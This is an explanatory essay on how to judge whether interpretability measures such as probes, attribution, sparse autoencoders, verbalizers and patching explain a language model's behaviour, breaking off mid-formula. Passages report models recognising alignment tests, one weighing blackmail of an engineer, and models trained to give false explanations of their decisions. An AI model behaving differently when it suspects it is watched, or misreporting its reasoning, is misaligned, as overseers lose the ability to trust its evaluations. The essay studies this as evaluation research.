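# How to judge whether a measure taken inside an AI model explains the model's behaviour

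## What is measured inside a model, and what it would have to show

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes what lies between as "long lists of numbers" in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers. Researchers can record all these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder because no programmer chose them. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, often billions of them, until its predictions improve, and the model uses those settings to compute the numbers.

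So researchers train a classifier on the lists to recover some property of the text, or have a second language model describe the numbers in English. A measure is any quantity that someone computes from a model's internal activity and offers as information about the model. The target model is the model whose behaviour needs explaining. Measures are fairly easy to produce and often look impressive, but it takes some work to establish whether a given measure explains anything the target model does.

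### Layers and representations

A language model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step works on each position separately. The list at a given layer and position while the model processes an input is a representation, which much of the literature calls an activation. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers, and current models are far larger.

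A toy model that represents each word with three numbers is enough to illustrate the principle. In this model, "was" starts as (0, 0, 0), "not" as (0, 1, 0) and "great" as (2, 0, 1). Its only layer reduces the first number at each position by three times the second number at the previous position. In "was great", the second number for "was" is 0, so "great" stays at (2, 0, 1). In "not great", the layer computes 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so "great" becomes (−1, 0, 1). After the layer, the first number indicates whether the phrase is praise, while the third still indicates only that the word on its own is a word of praise.

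Suppose the toy model now answers "positive" whenever the third number is above zero. It will get "not great" wrong, even though the first number in the same list indicates the right answer. Anyone who looked at the first number could classify these phrases better than the model does. Overwriting the −1 with a 2 would not change the model's answer, because the answer does not depend on that number.

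### Five kinds of method

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property, such as positive or negative sentiment, from a model's representations. The measure is usually the probe's accuracy on examples held back from training. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the toy model, weights of (1, 0, 0) make a perfect sentiment probe. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible representations, which is why researchers speak of a model's "sentiment direction".

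Attribution scores each part of one input by how much it contributed to one output. People usually view the scores as a heat map over the text. One common way to get the scores is to take the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if the numbers representing a given word changed very slightly.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode its input and then reconstruct it from the code. A sparse autoencoder does this with a model's representations, under a penalty that keeps almost all entries of the code at zero. It approximates each representation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. The features have no labels at first, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards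 only rebuilding representations from a few directions, so a set of features that nobody could interpret would score just as well.

A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's representations, which are lists of numbers, into words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the verbalizer receives one or more representations at placeholder tokens in its prompt, together with a question about them in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, the verbalizer receives no question. It writes a short description of a representation, a second network has to rebuild the representation from that description alone, and training rewards a close match. On three Claude models, the rebuilt representations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld object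 that a close match shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the representation. The description could still be wrong about what the representation does in the model.

Activation patching, unlike all of these, changes the target model while it runs. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, pair a sentence such as "This movie was great" with "This movie was terrible". They run the model on the first sentence and store its representations. Then they run it on the second, replace one component's representation with the stored one, and record how far the output moves towards the answer for "great". Changing an internal value in this way is an intervention, and the measure is the size of its effect.

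### A probe that reads film reviews

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes on three of Meta's Llama models. Their data included SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. On the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, their best probe classified 94.5% of the test sentences correctly. The same model got 72.1% when asked directly for the label and 49.9%, about chance, when asked to reason step by step first. The best probe was chosen from a search over twelve kinds of classifier, six ways of pooling the lists and every layer, so its score may be slightly too high, but even the simplest pooling method, which uses only the last token's list, gave 93.5%.

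The model may work out the sentiment of a review in its middle layers, but several quite different situations would produce the same number.

The dullest explanation for a probe's success is that the sentiment words are still there. A review containing "wonderful" gives the model a list of numbers for "wonderful", and a probe can learn which lists go with praise much as a spam filter learns which words go with spam. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), sentiment probes on four diffusion language models (which fill in a text over several passes) already reached between 81% and 88.5% at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. For one of the four, the later layers raised the best score by less than four points. In the two largest, accuracy rose above 97%, so the later processing added something. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for emotions reached 63.6%, a classifier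 that saw only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and guessing would give 10%, so word counts alone achieved about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

A probe's accuracy may instead come from the probe itself and its training set. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes probes that score well by memorising surface patterns, and others that recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A probe that has learned patterns specific to one dataset tends to fail on others. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests scored 98.8% on data like its training data but 7.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, so it had learned little about harmfulness itself.

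A third possibility is that the model, like the toy model, works out the sentiment, including negations, but its answer does not depend on the result. The 22-point gap between the small Llama's probe and its own answers fits this, though a model of that size may simply be bad at following the instruction. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama the gap nearly closes, at 96.1% against 93.4%, which is consistent with the model using what the probe finds but does not establish that it does.

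A property is decodable if a trained probe can recover it from a model's representation, and used if it has a causal effect on the model's output. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the property is decodable. Belinkov attributes this limit to the design of probing experiments, in which the model supplies the representations but its own task plays no part once the probe is applied. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from some layer, refusal is decodable there, but this does not yet show that the layer computes it.

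Interventions provide evidence that models use their representations of sentiment. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction from a model's representations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews. Their comparison of ways to find that direction suggests that the one that decodes sentiment best may not be the one that affects the model most. In GPT-2, the direction from a linear probe was the best at telling positive from negative words, at 89%, against 86% for a direction chosen for its effect on the output. But when they swapped values between reviews along each direction in Pythia, a larger model, the probe's direction flipped the verdict in 17% of pairs and the other in 54%.

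### Convincing and correct

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches how the model arrives at its output. The terms are older, but this usage follows Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which criticises researchers for often confusing the two. In the worst case it describes, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

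They also imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, so the system would do well in a user study even though its maps were designed to misstate what mattered to the model.

Film reviews are a less artificial case. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction, nearly half of the damage came from erasing it at the commas alone, where the model had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words. A heat-map that highlighted the commas would therefore be closer to the truth than one that highlighted "wonderful" and "loved", though most people would think the first was broken and find the second convincing. The probe's 94.5% can mislead in a similar way. Most readers will infer that the middle layers find the sentiment and that the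 model uses it to answer, but the score doesn't show whether the model uses it.

A person looking at an odd explanation cannot tell whether the method has failed or the model really is deciding on odd grounds, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring that degree an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

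### The review or the model

Whether a review is negative is a fact about the input, and anyone who has the review can check it. Reading the review can't settle whether the model would have answered differently if the reviewer had left out the word "tedious", which is a fact about how the model processes the input. The labels in SST-2 record what people thought of the sentences, so the probe's accuracy measures agreement with facts about the input.

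Verbalizers make it harder to tell whether an answer comes from the target model's representations or from the measuring tool, because they are language models and can answer questions about a text by themselves. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, reused questions from earlier tests of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model that saw only the text and the question answered 64% correctly on average. The better of two verbalization methods, which worked from the target model's representations, also reached 64%. With a second model, Ministral, that method scored 61% and the text-only baseline 68%. Success on such questions is therefore weak evidence about the target model.

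Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a test about the model rather than the text it reads. They show the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one more with the square beside a wrong option. They ask whether the square caused the model's mistake. The text alone can show that the square marks correct answers, but not that it caused the mistake, so they get the true answer by removing the square and running the model again. Scores on this test rose early in the verbalizer's training and then stopped improving, whatever design changes they tried. One explanation they consider is that the representations hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

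### Why auditors want these measures

When an auditor asks a model why it did something, the model can give fluent reasons that are unrelated to the computation that produced the behaviour. This is the usual argument for looking inside the model, and developers now act on it. Bazzani and Mossing describe natural language autoencoders as common in audits before a model's release.

In one test from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was going to retire it. It declined, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But the verbalizer's description of its representations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is faithful, the model's good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente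 and colleagues checked the description indirectly. For instance, when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, signs of suspicion in the descriptions tended to become rarer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same thing would happen if the model represented only how artificial the prompt looked, without believing it was being tested. That seems right, and the film-review example has the same problem.

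The same tool did better when its output led to something people could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

Broader trials are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI agents predicted how a target model would behave if its prompt changed. None of the three families of internal tools tested, including sparse autoencoders and verbalizers, improved on reading the transcript alone. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules, and trained some of them to give false explanations of those rules. When a model's own explanations were false or missing, gradient-based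 attribution improved an agent's accuracy in predicting its decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement.

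## Stating the claim the measure is meant to support

Sparse autoencoders did not help AI agents predict a model's behaviour. This result is evidence against some claims about them, but not against the claim that they reconstruct representations well, because a sparse autoencoder can do that and still be useless for prediction.

The first step in judging a measure is to write down what someone wants to conclude from it and what the method would compute with unlimited data. Joshi and colleagues call the second the method's estimand, a term from statistics. For the film-review probe, the conclusion might be that the model uses the sentiment it has worked out. The estimand is the share of new film-review sentences whose label a trained classifier can recover from the model's representations. The two are easy to confuse because both are about sentiment in the same model.

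### What each method estimates

All but the last row of this table follow Joshi and colleagues. The last applies Šekrst and Geld's objection to verbalizers.

| Method | What people often conclude | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents this property and works with it | How well a trained reader can recover the property from a representation (decodability) |
| Gradient attribution | This word is why the model gave this answer | How fast the output changes, at this one input, as the numbers for the word change slightly |
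| Ablation | The model needs this component | The average change in output when zero, or the component's average value, replaces its actual value |
| Activation patching | This is the mechanism | The average change in output after copying in a value from another run |
| Steering | The model has a variable for this concept | How the output shifts as one adds more of a direction to the representations |
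| Sparse autoencoder | These are the model's concepts | A set of directions that rebuilds representations well with few active at a time |
| Label for a feature | The feature stands for this concept | How well the label predicts which new texts activate the feature |
| Verbalizer trained on reconstruction | This is what the model is thinking | How closely a second network can rebuild the representation from the description |

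Measuring how much a word matters by its gradient and by the effect of deleting it can give completely different results. Suppose a model's score for "positive" equals the total strength of the praise in a review, capped at 1. If "wonderful" is the only praise and has strength 3, making it slightly stronger or weaker leaves the score at 1, so its gradient is 0. Deleting it lowers the score from 1 to 0. Both numbers are correct, but a heat-map of gradients would leave "wonderful" blank. Both also describe only this review, so a claim about what matters to the model in general needs an average over a stated collection of texts.

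Ablating a component measures the effect of removing it together with the rest of the system's reaction to the removal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the same region, the song suffers only for a while. The sudden silencing overstates what the region itself does because it also disrupts the circuits downstream. In language models, ablating an attention head can understate what the head does, because later components can partly compensate for its removal, by an amount that varies with the input.

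Even a clean ablation shows only that a component matters, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from knowing what it does. To support a claim about the component's role, researchers have to say which operation they think it performs and predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that A and B tend to be observed together. An interventional claim is that changing A changes B. A counterfactual claim is that, in one particular case, B would have been different if A had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next.

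The toy model from the previous section shows the difference between these claims. Its first number is associated with praise, but only overwriting its third number changes its answer. For the phrase "not great", the model would have answered correctly if the third number had been −1.

In a real model, a researcher can test an interventional claim about refusal by replacing the representation h at some layer with a chosen value h′ and comparing two rates, p(refusal | do(h = h′)) and p(refusal). The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. If the rates differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. This does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, because other components might have the same effect, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). For a counterfactual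 question, the researcher would start with one successful jailbreak and ask what change inside the model would have made it refuse. The answer would apply only to that run.

Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a language model than in a patient. Anyone with the model's weights can run the same prompt again with one number changed, but nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Joshi and colleagues still regard most counterfactual claims in the field as interventional results described in stronger language, because patching alone doesn't specify what to hold fixed. The bigger obstacle is probably linking concepts to numbers in the model. For example, a rerun can't show whether a model would have refused if it had noticed that the request was harmful until someone knows which numbers amount to noticing.

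To find out how often papers claim more than their evidence supports, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, once by the level of the method and once by the level of the language. The language was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims. In 12.4% it was two levels higher, for instance when authors reported a probe's accuracy as showing what a model "encodes". The rate was about the same inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

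That figure depends on a debatable rule that counts "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "decodable". A more lenient coding lowers the rate to 47%. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily readers could be misled than of how many findings are wrong, as Joshi and colleagues stress.

### An explanation as a simpler model

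*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) offers a single template for all these methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions.

On their account, an explanation is a simpler model that answers questions about the target model. Anyone proposing one has to choose three things: the questions, including how often each comes up; the admissible explanations, such as linear probes or subsets of the model's components; and an error measure D, which gives the distance between the explanation's answer and the true one. The expected error of an explanation e is then

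L(e) = E[ D( q(M), e(q) ) ]

where q is a question drawn at random from the chosen ones, q(M) is the true answer for the target model M, e(q) is the explanation's answer, and E stands for the average over questions. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest L.

For the film-review probe, each question is which label goes with the model's representation of a sentence. The admissible explanations are the kinds of classifier that Di Palma and colleagues tried. The error is 0 for the right label and 1 for the wrong one, so L, the average error, is the share of sentences that the probe gets wrong. For the probe with 94.5% accuracy, L is about 0.055.

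The same probe does much worse if the questions are about which label the model itself will give. The small Llama, asked directly, was wrong on 27.9% of sentences, and the probe was wrong on 5.5%. Assuming that both figures come from the same sentences, the probe and the model disagree on at least 22.4% of them (if the model shares all of the probe's mistakes) and at most 33.4% (if they never make a mistake on the same sentence). So the probe's error is 0.055 as an account of the correct labels, and between 0.224 and 0.334 as an account of the model's answers. The probe can't predict what the model would say if someone changed its representation, unless one assumes that the model reads sentiment from the representation in the same way as the probe.

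People who look for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour, make the same three choices differently. They ask what the model outputs when they ablate everything outside the circuit, allow any subset of components as a possible explanation, and measure how far the resulting output probabilities are from the full model's.

### Four ways of failing

The template gives Méloux and colleagues a way to separate problems that the literature tends to lump together as "fragility".

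The most familiar problem is estimation error, where the measured value is off because of too few examples, an unlucky random seed or a search that nobody corrected for. An accuracy of 94.5% on 1,000 test sentences has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Uncorrected searching is a bigger problem. If you test 600 quantities that have nothing to do with sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 30 will look significant. This is how a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity. A standard correction for the number of tests fixes this.

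An explanation can also fit poorly because the researcher admitted too narrow a range of explanations. If a model represented sentiment along a curve, even the best linear probe might do badly, and its low score would reflect the limits of linear probes. A high L for the best admissible explanation is the warning sign of this problem.

Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four. A question is identifiable if the evidence allows only one answer, but in interpretability several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. With probes and sparse autoencoders, this usually happens because too many explanations fit the recorded data, and stricter limits on which explanations are admissible can help. With ablation and patching, it may happen because the target model itself has two routes that each suffice for the same answer. More varied interventions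 may then tell the candidate explanations apart. Asking fewer questions never helps, because if some explanation answers all of them perfectly, dropping a few cannot rule out any rivals and may admit more.

Finally, the estimand may not match the claim, even when the measure is precise, well fitted and unique. For example, a probe's accuracy measures how well the probe can recover information from a model, but someone might cite it to show that the model uses that information. More data makes this mismatch harder to spot, because the error bars shrink around the wrong quantity.

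### What to report

Méloux and colleagues ask authors to do the following.

1. State the behaviour and the inputs under study, and the three choices: questions, admissible explanations and error measure.
2. Report the error that remains. For Di Palma and colleagues' last-token probe, it is 6.5%.
3. Say whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If probes on three layers do equally well, report all three, and don't name one as the place where the model finds sentiment.
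4. Give the uncertainty, including how much the result moves with the random seed, the dataset and the choices made in the analysis.
5. Compare the result with null models, which are systems built to lack the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights.
6. State the scope of the claim (descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic), its assumptions and the alternatives that remain open.

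Researchers need not write out the formula in a paper, as long as they could state the choices if asked. They can still pick questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers can at least see when this has happened. Méloux and colleagues exempt studies of what people understand and exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, put more weight on the assumptions. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant route through the model. Following the custom in econometrics, they want researchers who make causal claims to list such assumptions, test at least one and say how the conclusion changes if it fails. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section on its assumptions, and five treated a good score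 on a validation metric as sufficient causal support. They also report that none of a further 30 papers had such a section, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so this adds little evidence.

### Whether there is a true explanation to find

Filling in all six items does not settle what makes a simpler model an explanation rather than just a useful summary, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists six orientations in the field, including an "ambitious" and a "pragmatic" one.

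Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist view that a trained network already contains its explanation and the researcher's job is to extract it. They argue that a network that handles inputs it has never seen must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that the structure capturing those regularities exists whether or not anyone finds it. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. For example, one program may sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by repeatedly splitting it in half. A description of the first program would be false of the second, even though both return the same list.

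Realism in this form depends on the conjecture, openly stated by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. It also lacks an agreed target, because the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes. Méloux and colleagues don't reject realism, but they reply that a realist who wants the one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and that most common questions lack such evidence.

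Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it lets people predict or control. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team offers its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, as a warning. It had tracked how well the autoencoders rebuilt representations with few active features, and found it unclear what a better score meant. It learned more from testing a definite prediction, that probes built on a few features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and finding that they mostly didn't.

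Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task, like any other evidence, supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy and then fail on the real goal. A reader of the team's post worried instead that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

Another approach is to compare explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties that philosophers of science take to be signs of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies this approach to rival explanations, starting from a case in which two research groups studied how networks learn the same algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms that contradict each other. The virtues include simplicity, success on new data and unification, which means accounting for many observations together. An explanation is also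 better if it is hard to vary, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as every small change lowering its score. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the explanation, minus the explanation's complexity. For example, adding an exception that raises the log probability by 3 and the complexity by 10 lowers the score by 7.

The virtues are meant to support realism by identifying the explanation most likely to be true when several fit the data. It is doubtful how well they can do this. Simplicity alone can be defined in at least three ways, by the number of entities, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, and these definitions can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues add that many incompatible circuits are both faithful and as small as possible.

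Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about a model to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and care less about the form an explanation takes. In their example, a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el", and in the training data all doctors are male and all males are doctors. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects males" then fit the data equally well. The first would mean that the model infers gender from profession, while the second would be harmless. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor can distinguish them, and a researcher who predicts the result beforehand has made a claim that the test could prove wrong. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on the three standards and find that none clearly meets them all. Probing does best on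 reproducibility, sparse autoencoders fail that standard, and attention maps fail all three.

One result shows how far apart these views are. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's representations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team presents this as a good example of useful interpretability, because the intervention partly repaired an important test that had stopped working.

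A realist would want to know whether the direction is the model's own variable for "this is a test". By Joshi and colleagues' standards, the experiment shows that the direction can be used to change behaviour, but the stronger claim would need evidence that it works across many kinds of prompt and changes little else. Someone guided by explanatory virtues would ask whether the same account covers other findings, such as which prompts the model describes as tests, without a new exception for each. Lee and colleagues' standards would require a prediction made in advance, perhaps that subtracting the direction increases misbehaviour more in obvious tests than in realistic settings.

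If misbehaviour rose equally everywhere, the subtraction might have damaged the model, and the 8% would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when left alone. This should worry a pragmatist as much as a realist, since the figure was supposed to inform a decision about release. Méloux and colleagues point out that aiming for usefulness does not prevent spurious findings, or "dead salmons". The natural control here is to subtract other directions of the same size and see whether the rate rises just as much.

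## Comparing the measure with untrained and randomised models

Subtracting other directions of the same size is one case of a general control, which is to run the whole analysis on something that cannot contain the mechanism and see whether it finds the mechanism anyway. In neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues did this with a dead salmon in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They showed the fish 48 photographs and compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, separately for each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume. They counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001. They found a cluster of active voxels measuring 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

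A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of 0.001, noise alone should make about 130 of them appear active. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but in the five journals they checked, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the studies had not used one.

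Language models have also produced false positives like the dead salmon's. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an early language model from Google, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Dozens of comparisons between its activity and the reviews' sentiment gave some "significant" correlations, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The same correction for multiple comparisons removes weak correlations like these, but it doesn't help when a random network scores far above chance, as often happens with probes. Researchers have also got plausible-looking heat maps, circuits and sparse-autoencoder features from random networks. In these cases, the trained model's score has to be compared with a random network's, because chance is too easy to beat.

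### Choosing what to randomise

A null model keeps some of the target model's properties and destroys the rest. The main choices are below. "Embeddings" are the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score in the target model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Training contributed something |
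| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about each token by itself | The trained layers added something to the embeddings |
| One random layer | Everything learned in the other layers | What that layer learned matters |
| Randomly rotated representations | All distances and angles between representations | The finding depends on particular neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its representations | The probe found more than it would for arbitrary labels |
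| Early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | What the model had learned by then | Later training contributed something |

Rotating a model's activations is a good way to test the claim that one particular neuron stands for praise, but it is no use for testing a linear probe. Suppose the model represents praise as (1, 0) and criticism as (−1, 0), so that only the first neuron distinguishes them. Rotating by 45 degrees turns these into about (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7), and both neurons now distinguish them equally well. A linear probe retrained on the rotated activations does just as well as before, because it can learn new weights.

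Most of these nulls are easy to run. They don't require retraining the target model, and rotating representations or shuffling labels takes at most one extra pass over the data. Early checkpoints are the exception, because they exist only if the developer saved them.

### From null scores to a p-value

To run the test, a researcher scores the target model, scores B null models in exactly the same way, and computes

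p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1)

With 20 nulls, one of which beats the target model, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. If none does, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the target model itself. If the target were no different from the nulls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it would be in the top two with probability 2/21. This reasoning holds for any number of nulls, B. Using more nulls only lowers the smallest possible p, which is 1/101, or about 0.0099, with 100 nulls.

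The number of nulls limits how small p can be, which matters when someone tests many layers. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so twelve layers require p below about 0.0042, and reaching that takes at least 239 nulls, not 100. An alternative that needs fewer nulls is to compare the target model's best layer with the best layer of each null, so that there is only one test.

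The same goes for any other search. For instance, Di Palma and colleagues' best sentiment probe should be compared with the best probe their search would find in a Llama with random weights.

### Three probing results, tested again

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probing result, using 100 null models each time.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. BERT's representations were averaged over each sentence, and a linear probe was trained on every layer. The probes all did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on BERTs with random weights. The margin over the random models did grow towards the later layers.

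A random network can do well here because it gives each word an arbitrary but consistent vector. The average of these vectors is a rough record of which words the text contains, which is enough for a probe to detect words of praise. The result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the sample was fairly small and averaging over all the words favours a method that only counts them.

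The experiment on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) used 500 sentences and one probe per layer. As in earlier studies, accuracy was highest in the middle layers. Only in those layers was it significantly higher than in the random BERTs, and the margin was much smaller than the margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the embeddings and remains even after passing through random layers.

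In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes can predict a place's location from a language model's representation of its name. In the last experiment, Méloux and colleagues repeated one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on Pythia-160m, a small open model. They used probes to predict latitude and longitude and scored them by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. For the null models, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers.

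The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, perhaps because pieces of names such as "ville" and "grad" hint at a region. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. That figure is large partly because the null scores differ so little from one another. If their standard deviation were 0.004, a gap of 0.1 in R² would equal 25 standard deviations, so it is better to report the gap as well.

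The trained layers seem to add some information, but much of what the probe finds is already in the token embeddings. The model learned that geographic information during training, but its presence in the embeddings isn't evidence that the layers build a map.

Comparing the probe only with shuffled targets would have hidden this, because that test is easier to pass. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geographic probes, shuffled the target values ten times and reported how much lower the real probe's error was, as a fraction of the average error on shuffled targets. Errors of 6 and 10, for example, would give a reduction of 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Shuffling breaks every link between names and places, so even a probe that only associated "ville" with France would have a lower error than the shuffled baseline.

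### Heat maps that survive randomisation

Tests with random networks had already raised doubts about saliency maps, which are heat maps drawn over images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones in 17 steps, working down from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. Plain gradient maps changed a good deal. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network and produces much cleaner pictures, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model.

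They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. An explanation of the link between images and labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels. For example, if a heat map over a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

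Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, or do something similar, still showed the outline of a bird after several steps of randomisation, because the bird was in the input. But the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation had dropped to zero almost immediately. A person looking at the maps could easily have thought that these methods had explained the classifier.

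Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can make a good method fail the comparison. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too. They built tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Their evidence consists of example maps, which is a weakness because Adebayo and colleagues found visual inspection misleading, although Yona and Greenfeld did know which photograph the trained network's map should highlight.

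Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can pass. A common way to compare two maps A and B is a similarity score with a factor that is roughly

2 × covariance(A, B) / (variance(A) + variance(B))

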